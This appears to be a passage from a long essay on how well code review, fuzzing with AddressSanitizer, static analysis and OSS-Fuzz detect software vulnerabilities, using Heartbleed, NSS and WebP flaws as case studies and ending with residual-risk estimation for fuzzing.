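We need to know a reviewer's catch rate to judge how much to trust a review that finds nothing. If 500 of 1,000 pieces of code contain one flaw each, a reviewer who catches 40 percent of flaws and never raises a false alarm will catch 200 and miss 300. The reviewer will also pass the 500 sound pieces, so 800 pieces will get a clean review, and 300 of those will still have a flaw. A clean review therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to 37.5 percent.

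The same calculation works for any starting chance *p* and catch rate *c*:

chance of a flaw after a clean review = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

A second reviewer with the same catch rate, whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, catches 120 of the remaining 300 flaws. That leaves 180 flaws among 680 pieces of code, or about 26.5 percent. But if the second reviewer misses exactly the same flaws as the first, the chance of a flaw stays at 37.5 percent.

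The table repeats the calculation with catch rates from the two experiments, always starting from a 50 percent chance of a flaw.

| Flaw and instructions | Catch rate | Chance of a flaw after one clean review | Independent clean reviews needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging flaw, no mention of security | 3% | 49% | 96 |
| Unchecked number, no mention of security | 21% | 44% | 13 |
| Logging flaw, with the instruction | 46% | 35% | 5 |
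| MD5 flaw, with the instruction | 61% | 28% | 4 |
| SQL injection, no mention of security | 65% | 26% | 3 |

The 96 should not be taken literally, because it depends on a single person who found the flaw, and that person worked for a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake. Still, for most of these flaws, a clean review from someone who was not thinking about security is very weak evidence that the flaw is absent. Giving reviewers the instruction raises the chance of catching the logging flaw more than adding dozens of reviewers without it.

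The last column is also too optimistic for real projects, where nobody knows in advance how hard a flaw is to see. Suppose half of all flaws are as easy as the SQL injection and half are as hard as the unchecked number. The average catch rate is then 43 percent. If every flaw had that catch rate, five clean reviews would lower the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to 5.6 percent. But the first few reviewers catch most of the easy flaws, leaving mainly hard ones, so the correct figure is 13.4 percent. Even reviewers who work independently tend to miss the same flaws if those flaws are hard for everyone, which limits how much adding reviewers helps.

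A second look by the same person may help even less. Of the people who had missed the unchecked number, 13 percent found it on their second attempt, after the warning, compared with 21 percent of fresh readers who had no warning. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Henson's second pass over the heartbeat code, two months after the first, added little protection.

### How long flaws last in real projects

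The volunteers each reviewed a small piece of code once. In real projects, many people examine the code over years, so project records could show whether they eventually find what a single reviewer misses. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. They measured each lifetime up to the repair rather than the first report, so the lifetimes are slightly longer than latency.

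The flaws stayed in the code for about four years on average, with a median of about three. The average varied widely between projects, from two years for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to seven for OpenSSL and almost nine for the network tool tcpdump. Heartbleed became famous for the damage it could do, but it lasted two years and three months, less than a third of OpenSSL's average. The original Shellshock flaw was exceptional in lasting 25 years.

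#### Estimating when a flaw entered the code

Developers rarely record when a flaw was introduced, so researchers estimate the date from its repair. The `git blame` command shows which change last modified a given line, and when. Alexopoulos and colleagues ran it on the lines that each repair removed and on the lines next to those it added. They averaged the dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines.

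Suppose a repair inserts a missing check, and the command traces three neighbouring lines to 1 January 2010 and one to 1 January 2014. The weighted average is 1 January 2011. If the 2014 line introduced the flaw, the estimate is three years too early.

Errors of that size are common. The researchers tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced. On average it overstated a vulnerability's lifetime by only 117 days, but the standard deviation of the error was over 900 days. The method is close to useless for dating a single flaw, but the errors largely cancel out in an average over many. The researchers did not report averages for fewer than 20 vulnerabilities.

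#### Flaws that nobody has found yet

A more serious problem is that the data includes only flaws that somebody found and fixed. Suppose ten flaws entered a program ten years ago, and people found five after two years each but never found the rest. The average lifetime in the records would be two years, but the hidden flaws have already lasted ten, so the true average is at least six. The original Shellshock flaw would have been missing from any such average on 11 September 2014, despite its age.

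This also makes trends hard to interpret. The average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days a year. That could mean that projects are clearing out a backlog of old flaws, or that they are adding new ones as fast as they remove the old. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because the distribution of lifetimes kept roughly the same shape as the average rose. They also expected modern fuzzing to raise the lifetimes of Linux's memory flaws at first, as it exposed old ones, and then to lower them, but they saw neither effect. However, many bugs that fuzzers find never get a CVE number, so the benefit may not appear in the data.

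Other datasets are broadly consistent with long lifetimes. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* covers 3,663 vulnerabilities from 1,096 projects. Half of the vulnerabilities went unfixed for more than a year. Developers mostly fixed them by adding code, particularly input checks, so missing checks like the one in OpenSSL seem to be a common flaw.

Some evidence suggests that sustained attention makes code safer. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed the operating system OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. Both became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. In the 11 projects, vulnerable code was also younger on average than code in general, which suggests that searching for flaws has some effect.

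But none of these datasets records who read the code or what they were looking for, so they can't show whether reviewers missed a flaw or nobody read the code that contained it. Studies that compare projects or changes by how much review they received should give better evidence, but their results conflict. According to Braz and colleagues, several found that more reviews and more reviewers made software safer, while one on Chromium contradicted them. Another study of Chromium found that only about 1 percent of review comments concerned possible security flaws, so more reviewers there might not have meant much more attention to security.

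### How well the experiments fit the cases

Henson's review of the heartbeat code most resembles the reviews by volunteers who had been told nothing about security. He was checking a new feature and missed an unchecked number. Nearly four in five of those volunteers missed the same kind of flaw, so his mistake looks ordinary rather than negligent. A short instruction raised the share who found the logging flaw from 3 to 46 percent, which partly answers Kaminsky's complaint that finding Heartbleed should not have required someone as skilled as Mehta.

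More readers could well have made up for Henson's mistake with Heartbleed. At a catch rate of 21 percent, there is about a 91 percent chance that at least one of ten independent readers notices the flaw. This supports the "many eyes" claim, provided that ten people really do read the lines. At the 3 percent rate for the logging flaw, the chance is only about 26 percent, so ten readers would probably have missed a subtler flaw unless they were looking for security problems.

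The experiments probably understate what a specialist can do. Mehta was a professional who chose to look for flaws and could spend weeks on it, whereas almost all the volunteers were general developers working for a small donation to charity. Newer experiments can also be short. *Helpful or Harmful? (2026)* compares people repairing vulnerable code with and without a language model, and allows 30 minutes for each task.

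In another respect, the experiments were easier than a real audit. The volunteers read about 150 lines, all of them relevant. OpenSSL had more than 400,000 lines, and Mehta had to stay focused through a great many sound ones before he reached the faulty ones. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of flaws in a short exercise may do much worse on the third day of an audit. We don't know which of these differences matters more, so the measured rates could be too high or too low for a long audit by an expert.

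People can still miss a flaw when they know what to look for, as the two failed Stagefright repairs showed. Two cases are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they are consistent with an experiment in which about four in ten reviewers missed the MD5 flaw despite being told to look for flaws.

### A study that could settle the question

Evidence is missing on what share of flaws experts catch when they have enough time. To measure this, researchers could plant new flaws in several real libraries, since experts would recognise famous flaws, and leave some copies unchanged to measure false alarms. Perhaps twenty professional auditors would each review the code separately for three weeks. Groups of ordinary developers would review the same code, some told to look for security flaws and others not. The researchers would record which files each person opened, to distinguish flaws that reviewers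 read past from flaws they never reached. They could also ask reviewers to fix the flaws and run hidden tests on the fixes, as *Helpful or Harmful?* does to expose fixes that only appear to work.

Whether the auditors missed the same flaws would matter as much as their average score. If each auditor missed a different fifth of the flaws, three or four of them together would catch nearly all of them, and the attention view would be right that OpenSSL mainly needed money for more audits. If they all missed the same fifth, hiring more auditors would not help, and the case for fuzzing and safer design would be much stronger. The study would require 60 person-weeks of expensive work from the auditors alone. Companies that already pay several firms to audit the same software might be able to run a cheaper version by planting a few flaws in it first and publishing how many each firm found.

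## Would fuzzing have found Heartbleed before anyone knew of it?

Experts today know about the missing check in OpenSSL's heartbeat code, so having them review it can't show whether they would have noticed the flaw in 2012. A fuzzer doesn't rely on that knowledge, so anyone can still test one on the old version. Hanno Böck did this in April 2015, and AFL found Heartbleed in about six hours. But Böck knew about the flaw when he set up the test, and AFL's inventor doubted how much the result proved.

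### Why a leaking server looked healthy

Most fuzzers missed Heartbleed because it seldom caused a crash. OpenSSL read past the end of a message, but it nearly always had permission to read the memory that came next. Several protections of the time could not help either, because they dealt only with writing. For example, a canary is a known value that the compiler places near a buffer so that the program can later check whether it has been overwritten, but reading past the end of the buffer doesn't change that value.

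The fuzzer also had to send a false length. Wheeler gives the example of Sulley, a fuzzer that builds messages from a description. By default, it makes every declared length match the data, so it could have sent thousands of strange heartbeats without triggering the flaw.

A handwritten test would have needed less tooling than fuzzing. The heartbeat standard requires the receiver to discard a message with a false length, so any reply is a failure. Wheeler thinks a set of tests with a wrong value in each field would have found Heartbleed immediately, but most developers mainly test whether correct input gives correct output.

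### How AddressSanitizer makes an over-read crash

AddressSanitizer (ASan) gives a fuzzer the missing signal. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) explains that the tool keeps a record, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may use. Each shadow byte describes eight bytes of ordinary memory. A value of 0 means the program may use all eight, a value *k* from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first *k*, and a negative value means it may use none. To find the right shadow byte, ASan divides the address by eight and adds a fixed number.

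ASan also puts a forbidden strip, called a redzone, on each side of every buffer. Suppose a program sets aside 10 bytes at addresses 800 to 809:

| Addresses | Contents | Shadow value |
|---|---|---|
| 792–799 | Redzone | Negative |
| 800–807 | First eight bytes of the buffer | 0 |
| 808–815 | Last two bytes of the buffer, then six forbidden bytes | 2 |
| 816–823 | Redzone | Negative |

The compiler inserts a check before each read or write. Address 809 is the second byte of its group, and the shadow value of 2 allows it. Address 810 is the third, so ASan stops the program and reports which line of code caused the error.

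ASan can miss a read that skips over the redzone. If a program reads position 500 of a 100-byte buffer, the read may land in another valid buffer, and ASan reports nothing. ASan could not miss Heartbleed this way, because the bug copied one unbroken run of bytes that started inside the buffer and had to cross the redzone to leave it.

On standard benchmarks, programs with ASan ran 73 percent slower on average and used 3.4 times as much memory. Server programs took 1.5 to 4 times as long, according to slides by Serebryany (2011). This slowdown is tolerable for fuzzing, where the same program may run millions of times. Valgrind, an older tool that also detects over-reads, makes programs about 20 times slower by Böck's estimate.

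The slides date from November 2011, a month before Henson added the heartbeat code, and ASan was publicly available in 2012. A free tool that could expose the flaw was therefore available for most of the time the flaw existed. Christopher Celi of NIST, the US standards institute, confirmed in July 2014 that ASan could detect the attack. He told Wheeler that a vulnerable OpenSSL built with ASan answered normal heartbeats but stopped at a malicious one and reported a 65,535-byte read. Valgrind detected the attack too. But Celi sent a message he already knew was an attack, so his test did not show whether a fuzzer would have produced one.

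### Böck's experiment

In *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Böck (2015) set out to test whether fuzzing would have found the bug before anyone knew of it. He tried to build a set-up that someone might have built without knowing about Heartbleed.

AFL could only supply input to a program through files, whereas Heartbleed needed a network connection. Böck therefore wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL, a client and a server, exchanged messages through buffers. The program saved each message of the handshake, the exchange that opens a TLS connection, as a file. It could also replace any one message with a file he chose. He gave AFL the first message, the client's greeting, as its only seed.

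He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AFL's instructions and ASan. ASan reserves many terabytes of address space, although it uses little of it, so he had to turn off AFL's memory limit. He chose a very short encryption key to speed up each run. In some runs he altered OpenSSL's random number generator to produce only ones, so that the same input would always take the same path, but this made no noticeable difference to the time AFL needed.

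The first crash came after about six hours. According to ASan's report, the function that handles heartbeats tried to read 32,768 bytes and read past the end of a 17,736-byte block.

The seed contained no heartbeat, so AFL had to make one. Böck did not publish the intermediate inputs, but two changes may have been enough. The first byte of a TLS message gives its type, which is 22 for a handshake message such as the greeting and 24 for a heartbeat. AFL routinely adds small numbers to each byte, and adding 2 to this one turns the greeting into a heartbeat. A few bytes later, the greeting has a 1 that marks it as a greeting, but in a heartbeat the same 1 marks a request. OpenSSL would then read the next two bytes as the payload length. In a short greeting both are 0, and flipping the highest bit of the pair gives 32,768, the size in ASan's report.

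The declared length also had to be large enough for OpenSSL to read past the end of the 17,736-byte block, the buffer where it stored incoming messages. A short greeting fills only a small part of that buffer. With a declared length of 10,000, OpenSSL would have leaked leftovers from earlier messages in the same buffer, and ASan would have reported nothing because the program was allowed to read the whole block. Nearly three-quarters of the lengths that two bytes can hold are large enough to run past the end, so this requirement probably didn't slow AFL much. A milder version of the flaw, limited to a few thousand bytes, could have leaked passwords without ASan detecting it.

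Böck was confident that fuzzing could have found Heartbleed, but he did not claim that AFL could easily have done so in early 2014. AFL existed then, but hardly anyone knew of it. Early versions needed extra work to support 64-bit programs, and Böck remembered that he could not get AFL to run with ASan until several problems were fixed.

After he published the result, Kostya Serebryany, one of ASan's creators, told him that libFuzzer, Serebryany's own fuzzer and part of the LLVM compiler project, had found the flaw even faster. In September 2016 Serebryany added the vulnerable version of OpenSSL to libFuzzer's tests, and Google's *Finding Heartbleed* now uses the rediscovery as a beginner's exercise for ClusterFuzz, its system for running fuzzers on many machines. The result is repeatable, but everyone who has repeated it already knew about the flaw.

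### Did OpenSSL's memory management hide the flaw?

For a few weeks in 2014, many people believed that ASan could not have helped, because OpenSSL kept some used buffers on its own list, called a freelist, instead of returning them to the operating system's allocator. Unangst wrote in *heartbleed vs malloc.conf* that this made any protection in the system's allocator useless. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD project, made a similar, widely quoted complaint.

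James Kupsch and Barton Miller went further in a paper of 22 April 2014. They thought OpenSSL took large blocks from the system and cut them into smaller buffers. If so, ASan would have put redzones only around the large blocks, and an over-read from one small buffer into the next would not have touched a redzone. Wheeler relied on their paper and wrote in early versions of his essay that fuzzers would probably have missed Heartbleed even with such tools.

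OpenSSL instead kept whole buffers on its freelist and reused them whole. If the list had no buffer of the right size, OpenSSL asked the system's allocator for a new one. Every buffer, new or reused, therefore had its own redzones. Chris Rohlf had already described the freelist correctly on 11 April, in a post for Leaf SR (2014). OpenSSL allocated the reply buffer without using the list at all. Reinhold worked this out from the code in *Heartbleed and malloc* (2014), and Salz confirmed it the next day. Kupsch and Miller corrected their paper in May, and Wheeler corrected his essay.

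Böck's experiment confirmed that the freelist did not hide the bug from the fuzzer. He first turned the freelist off, because he too had read the complaints about it, but he got the same crash with OpenSSL's default settings.

The critics were right about a different bug. Dukhovni (2014) notes that when developers turned off the freelist, they uncovered a place where OpenSSL kept using a buffer after releasing it. Unangst thought any test with a normal allocator would have exposed that mistake as soon as somebody made it. The freelist also left the contents of old messages in memory, where Heartbleed could leak them.

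### Why static analysers missed it

Static analysers do not need a message that triggers the flaw, which seemed to give them an advantage over fuzzers. But Coverity, one of the best-known, reported 151 defects in OpenSSL and not Heartbleed, according to Regehr, a computer scientist who went through the list with his students. When he removed OpenSSL's special memory functions and ran it again, Coverity reported 173 new defects, but still not Heartbleed. Miller, Kupsch and colleagues knew of no static tool that had found the flaw before its disclosure (*Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, 2016).

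An analyser can find Heartbleed only if it identifies the payload length as "tainted", meaning that it comes from outside the program and hasn't been checked. Coverity tries to trace outside data from where it enters the program. Synopsys, which owned Coverity at the time, said this failed in OpenSSL because the route from the network to the heartbeat code was so convoluted that Coverity's own engineers had trouble following it by hand. A more aggressive analysis would have taken far too long or overwhelmed developers with false alarms.

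The engineers found a way round this within days. Network protocols and most processors store the bytes of a number in opposite orders, so programs must swap the bytes of numbers that arrive from a network. OpenSSL did this with the payload length just before using it. Coverity now treats swapped bytes as a sign of outside data and warns if the program uses the resulting number in a dangerous way, such as to set the length of a copy. The new rule found Heartbleed and a handful of other suspected flaws in OpenSSL, though the engineers believed the others were false alarms. Coverity (2014) announced the update on 25 April, 18 days after the disclosure.

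Regehr, in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, called the idea simple, sensible and obvious "in retrospect". He also pointed out that an analyser that flagged every line as dangerous would find Heartbleed, so finding it proves little unless the tool also avoids flagging sound code. Wheeler thought the new rule was clever but narrow, because it would help mainly with flaws very similar to Heartbleed.

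Some static tools report any operation they cannot prove safe, instead of looking for suspicious patterns. Regehr thought one of these, Frama-C, would have flagged the heartbeat code. It calculates the largest value each number can take, and would have warned that a copy of up to 65,535 bytes could read past the end of the source buffer. But he did not expect anyone to get OpenSSL through Frama-C in under three weeks.

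### Zalewski's objection

Zalewski replied to Böck the same day, saying he had always been sceptical of such claims for other people's tools and should treat his own, AFL, no differently. He wrote in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* (2015) that when someone sets out to find a known bug, it is "almost impossible to avoid subconsciously optimizing for the expected outcome". He proposed asking instead whether anybody would have thought of running the tool in this way, on this code, before the flaw was known, and if so, why nobody had done it.

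Böck acted in good faith, but he had to make several choices, and knowing about the flaw could still have influenced each one.

| Böck's choice | How likely was it in early 2014? |
|---|---|
| To test OpenSSL | Very likely, since it was an obvious target |
| To send AFL's inputs through a TLS connection | Unlikely, since AFL accepted only files and somebody had to write a special program |
| To add ASan | Possible but awkward, as Böck's own failed attempt shows |
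| To start with the first handshake message | Likely for anyone who had got this far |
| To wait six hours | Likely, since AFL users often let it run for days |

The second choice is the most doubtful. Shortly before the experiment, Böck had used AFL to test files that OpenSSL reads, and found two bugs that another researcher, Brian Carpenter, had already found in the same way. So even a year after Heartbleed, two people using AFL on OpenSSL had both begun with the part that was easy to test. Also, if AFL had found nothing in a week, Böck might well have changed the set-up and tried again, or written nothing, so a failed attempt might have gone unreported.

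Wheeler accepted the criticism as fair, but offered ordinary reasons why nobody had done it. Fuzzers had a reputation for reaching only shallow code, and had rarely detected over-reads. People needed time to learn that fuzzers had improved in both respects. Testing a network protocol with AFL also took extra work, though the technique was not new. He thought Böck's result was more valuable than Coverity's rule, because Böck's program would expose many kinds of memory error and contained nothing specific to heartbeats. Zalewski recalled makers of static analysers claiming that their products would have found Heartbleed, but Wheeler corrected him, saying that the reputable makers he had read admitted that theirs had not.

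In his next message, Zalewski agreed that the experiment had some value as an "interesting anecdote" and a guide for others, but he still would not give AFL an "easy pass".

### Codenomicon's years of testing

Codenomicon was the one company whose fuzzer found Heartbleed without prior knowledge of the bug. The fuzzer was built for TLS, and the company had a commercial reason to find flaws. According to Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017), Codenomicon's researchers had found vulnerabilities in OpenSSL or GnuTLS in 2004, 2008 and 2012. But in SAFECode's *Interview with Mike Ahmadi*, a Codenomicon director said that the company had tested TLS "for years" and initially missed Heartbleed because its technology "had not yet advanced enough to catch the bug".

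That is a candid admission from a company that sold fuzzers, but Codenomicon could have missed the flaw for two years at most, because OpenSSL first shipped it in March 2012. Karjalainen had also only just added heartbeats to the tool when it found the flaw, so the fuzzer may not have sent any heartbeat messages before then.

The advance Ahmadi meant was Safeguard, which examines a server's replies instead of waiting for a crash. According to Wheeler, who got his information from Codenomicon, Safeguard first measures the size of replies to valid messages. If a damaged message produces a much larger reply, it issues a warning and checks whether the contents look like leaked data. Karjalainen stresses the engineers who noticed the large reply, but Codenomicon says the tool flagged it at once and that a person would have been unlikely to spot it among hundreds of thousands of lines of test logs.

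Safeguard grew out of a 2012 flaw that let people skip a login check. Its size check was meant to detect attacks in which a small message makes a server send a large amount of data to someone else, and it was not designed specifically to find over-reads. Zalewski thought its success with Heartbleed looked like "a lucky coincidence" and considered ASan more dependable, but Safeguard has the advantage of working on equipment whose source code the tester does not have.

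Because OpenSSL's source was public, Codenomicon did not need to wait for Safeguard. From 2012 it could have run its existing fuzzer against a copy built with ASan, if somebody had added heartbeats and false lengths to the tests. This answers Zalewski better than Böck's experiment does, because it does not depend on AFL. The tools were available for most of those two years, but nobody is known to have combined them in this way.

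### What somebody had to foresee

Fuzzing could find Heartbleed without anyone suspecting a missing length check. Böck's set-up had no rule about lengths, and AFL probably made its heartbeat message by altering a message of another type. A person reviewing the code has to think to check each number that comes from outside the program, whereas fuzzing only requires someone to decide to test the opening of a TLS connection with a harness and a memory checker. That decision is much easier to make in advance, and one harness can expose many different bugs.

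But the simplest harness worked partly because the vulnerable versions of OpenSSL, oddly, answered heartbeats before the handshake was complete, when messages are not yet encrypted. If OpenSSL had accepted heartbeats only afterwards, AFL would have had to produce a correctly encrypted message, which random changes to a file will practically never do. Somebody would have had to build a harness that encrypted each input, and would have needed a reason to test that far into the connection. In reply to Zalewski, Arnold (2015), a security engineer at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, called Böck's trick clever but thought it would not extend far beyond the handshakes of a handful of protocols.

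In the last message of the exchange, Wheeler conceded that the only way to learn how well the method works is to test it more thoroughly and on more network protocols. Testers doing that cannot tune the search towards a flaw that nobody has found yet.

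## What does a clean fuzzing run show?

Many fuzzing runs end without finding a flaw, and the tester then has to decide whether the code is sound or the fuzzer could not reach its flaws. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in programs that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source software, had tested for years.

### How OSS-Fuzz works

Google had already found thousands of bugs by fuzzing parts of its Chrome browser. According to the project page, *OSS-Fuzz*, the company wanted to offer open-source developers the same service. It launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which had paid two of OpenSSL's main developers after Heartbleed. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day, covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential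 security flaws.

Before OSS-Fuzz can test a project, someone has to write harnesses and build instructions for it. OSS-Fuzz then builds the latest version of the code, by default once a day, as *Raise or Check?* (2026) describes. ClusterFuzz runs the harnesses, using fuzzers such as libFuzzer and AFL++ together with sanitizers. After each session, OSS-Fuzz reports which lines of code the fuzzers ran.

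According to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025. By August it was fuzzing 1,320 projects. Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 of the bugs in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* and concluded that the service often found them quickly and that developers often fixed them quickly. But these totals don't measure how much the fuzzers missed. For that, we need flaws that people later found in other ways.

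### Code that no harness reached

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which opens video and audio files on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* says OSS-Fuzz missed the vulnerabilities because it had only two active harnesses for GStreamer, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and those two ran about 19 percent of GStreamer's code.

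Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, had 16 harnesses and about 60 percent coverage. Evince, Ubuntu's default document viewer until version 25.04, uses Poppler but also came with DjVuLibre, a library for a less common format. OSS-Fuzz did not build DjVuLibre, and a flaw in it let an attacker take over a computer if its owner opened a malicious file. GitHub also blames false confidence. Some developers enrol a project and then forget about it, even when the build has failed and testing has stopped.

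Fuzzing can miss bugs even when a project has many harnesses. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote new harnesses. The model drafted a harness, corrected it until it compiled, ran it briefly, and later separated crashes caused by real bugs from those caused by mistakes in the harness. The new harnesses reached more code in 272 projects and exposed 26 vulnerabilities, all in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL. Google thinks that it had probably been there for two decades and that no existing harness could have found it.

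Another of the 26 flaws was in cJSON, a library that reads JSON data, in a function that already had a harness written by a person. The same code can behave differently under different settings, so a harness that calls a function in only one way may miss a flaw that another call would expose.

The clearest example of misleading coverage comes from NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library. NSS set aside 2,048 bytes for certain digital signatures but copied in signatures of any length. Ormandy (2021) could crash it with three short commands. The code dated from 2003, and attackers could have exploited it since 2012. Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw, CVE-2021-43527, as critical, although it did not affect Firefox.

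NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, and Mozilla also fuzzed it separately. Ormandy found that each harness tested one component alone. One harness decoded data such as public keys, then discarded the results without verifying a signature. Another opened TLS connections, but always with the same certificates, so it ran the verification code without varying the signature. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the harnesses in one report, where the faulty lines looked well tested. Ormandy recommended reporting each harness's coverage separately.

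### Inputs too exact to reach by mutation

Sometimes a fuzzer cannot build the right input even with a good harness. In September 2023, Google fixed CVE-2023-4863, a flaw in the WebP image library libwebp that Apple had reported and attackers were already exploiting. According to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, OSS-Fuzz had tested the relevant part of the library extensively.

WebP can compress an image by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. Each image describes the tables that the decoder needs to translate the codes back. The library set aside enough memory for the largest set of valid tables, but it wrote each table into that memory before it had finished checking that the table was valid. To write past the end of the memory, an attacker had to supply four valid tables of the maximum size, then a fifth that was invalid in a very particular way. If one bit was wrong,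 the library rejected the image without harm.

Coverage gives a fuzzer little help with this, because a table slightly closer to the maximum size mostly runs the same code as before. After the fix, Google released a new fuzzer just for this part of the library. Isosceles tried it briefly on the vulnerable version, and it did not find the flaw. A commenter on Mozilla's bug report, *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, noted that Mozilla's existing fuzzer detected the flaw when given the attack file, so the harness and oracle worked and only the search had failed. Years of automated search had missed the flaw. Isosceles suspects that whoever discovered it did so by reading the code, wondering why it didn't check the size of the tables, and persisting until they found out.

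The exact input needed to trigger a flaw can also be a single number. In an example from GitHub, a web server divides by 4,312 minus a number the visitor supplies. The fuzzer ran that line 1,910 times without trying 4,312, so it never caused the division by zero. A coverage report would still show the line as fully tested. GitHub's remedy is to make the fuzzer treat different ranges of a chosen number as different paths, but somebody has to guess which numbers matter.

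A fuzzer guided by coverage can even discard a useful input. Ormandy describes a program with two commands that use the same routine. The first passes it a size chosen by the user, which can be dangerous, and the second always passes it a safe size. An input with the second command runs every line that an input with the first would run, plus a few more, so a fuzzer that trims its collection may discard the input with the first command. Ormandy's own fuzzer avoided this by recording which function had called which. It found the NSS flaw, but he doubted that this vindicated his method because he thought even rudimentary fuzzing could have found the flaw.

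### Limits on size and running time

Fuzzers need to run many tests a second, so testers limit how large each input can be and how long each test can take. The NSS harnesses accepted at most 10,000 bytes, but a server can present a certificate of up to 16,777,215 bytes. Ormandy lists this limit among the reasons fuzzing missed the flaw, but he also notes that a few kilobytes of junk could trigger it, so the limit probably made discovery less likely rather than impossible.

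Some flaws require larger inputs or longer runs than fuzzers normally allow. GitHub cites CVE-2022-40303, a flaw in libxml2, a library for reading structured text. Triggering it requires more than 2 gigabytes of input. Another flaw, in Poppler, appears only after a counter has increased about 4.3 billion times and wrapped round to zero. Demonstrating it took 12 hours, while most fuzzers stop each test well before one second. GitHub knows of no effective way to fuzz for such flaws and suggests other methods, including reading the code.

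### Failures that cause no crash

A fuzzer can also try the input that triggers a flaw and report nothing, as with Heartbleed. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* gives a rough idea of how many flaws fuzzers might miss this way. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sorted 14,090 flaws that its AI system had reported in open-source code, and only 8 percent were of the kinds that fuzzers usually catch. Many of the others were permission flaws, which let someone do something they should not. The company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the figure. A system that reads code may also report more of the flaws that fuzzers miss, which would lower the percentage.

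Fuzzing can find bugs that don't cause crashes if testers have another sign of failure to check for. Hanno Böck did this for arithmetic in OpenSSL, as he explained on his blog, The Fuzzing Project. Encryption often requires raising a large number to a power, dividing the result by another number and taking the remainder. For example, 3 to the power of 4 is 81, and dividing 81 by 7 leaves a remainder of 4. If a library returned 5 instead, nothing would crash, and nobody would notice such an error by eye in numbers hundreds of digits long.

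Böck ran the same calculation in OpenSSL and another library, libgcrypt, and made his harness abort if the answers differed. AFL treats an abort as a crash, so it could detect wrong arithmetic, and it found CVE-2015-3193. A tester can sometimes get both answers from one library, for example by squaring a number, multiplying it by itself and comparing the results. Neither comparison will catch a mistake that makes both answers wrong in the same way.

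An earlier bug in OpenSSL's squaring function gave a wrong answer for only one input in 2<sup>128</sup>. A tester trying 10 trillion random inputs a day would need about 93 sextillion years on average to hit it. Ralph-Philipp Weinmann found it again with AFL and a simple harness. He already knew about the bug, but the result still shows that a guided search can find bugs that random sampling is very unlikely to hit.

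AFL had much less success with another part of OpenSSL, its code for authenticating messages. Cryptographers often write such code without branches, so that attackers cannot learn secrets by observing how it runs. AFL detected only two paths through it, so it had almost nothing to guide its search.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has yet to find

Even with a good harness and a good oracle, it is hard to tell how much remains to be found. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed borrowing a method from ecologists, who catch only some of the animals when they survey a forest and so have to estimate how many species they have not seen.

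The rare species provide most of the information. Suppose an ecologist catches 1,000 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the sample. The chance that the next bird belongs to an entirely new species is then about 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. If every species had appeared dozens of times, a new one would be much less likely. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who used it in breaking German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts:

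chance that the next one is new ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number sampled

In fuzzing, each input is an animal, and each distinct path through the program is a species. Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer, the memory checker, on a library that reads JPEG images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
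| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for the next new path | 1 minute 36 seconds | 15 minutes 9 seconds |

AFL found no crashes. Böhme calls the chance that the next input causes a first crash the residual risk. He counted a crash as a new species, so this risk cannot be larger than the chance that the input does anything new, which was less than one in a million after 24 hours.

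Böhme also estimated the total number of paths AFL could ever find. After 24 hours, he estimated that AFL had found 97.9 percent of them, which implies a total of about 5,200. But by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so the estimated total was too low.

The remaining risk is hard to estimate partly because AFL builds new inputs from the ones that worked, so its chance of reaching a particular error can rise during the run. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias and offer new estimates that allow for it. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), such work has shown that the older methods significantly underestimate the risk.

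The method can also overestimate the chance of finding something new. Testers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and the formula then estimates how many new pieces the next input will reach. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that this estimate is only an upper limit on the chance of finding anything new. If one input in a million reaches a function with 50 new pieces, the formula gives 50 in a million, although the chance of a discovery is one in a million.

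### What three clean weeks would prove

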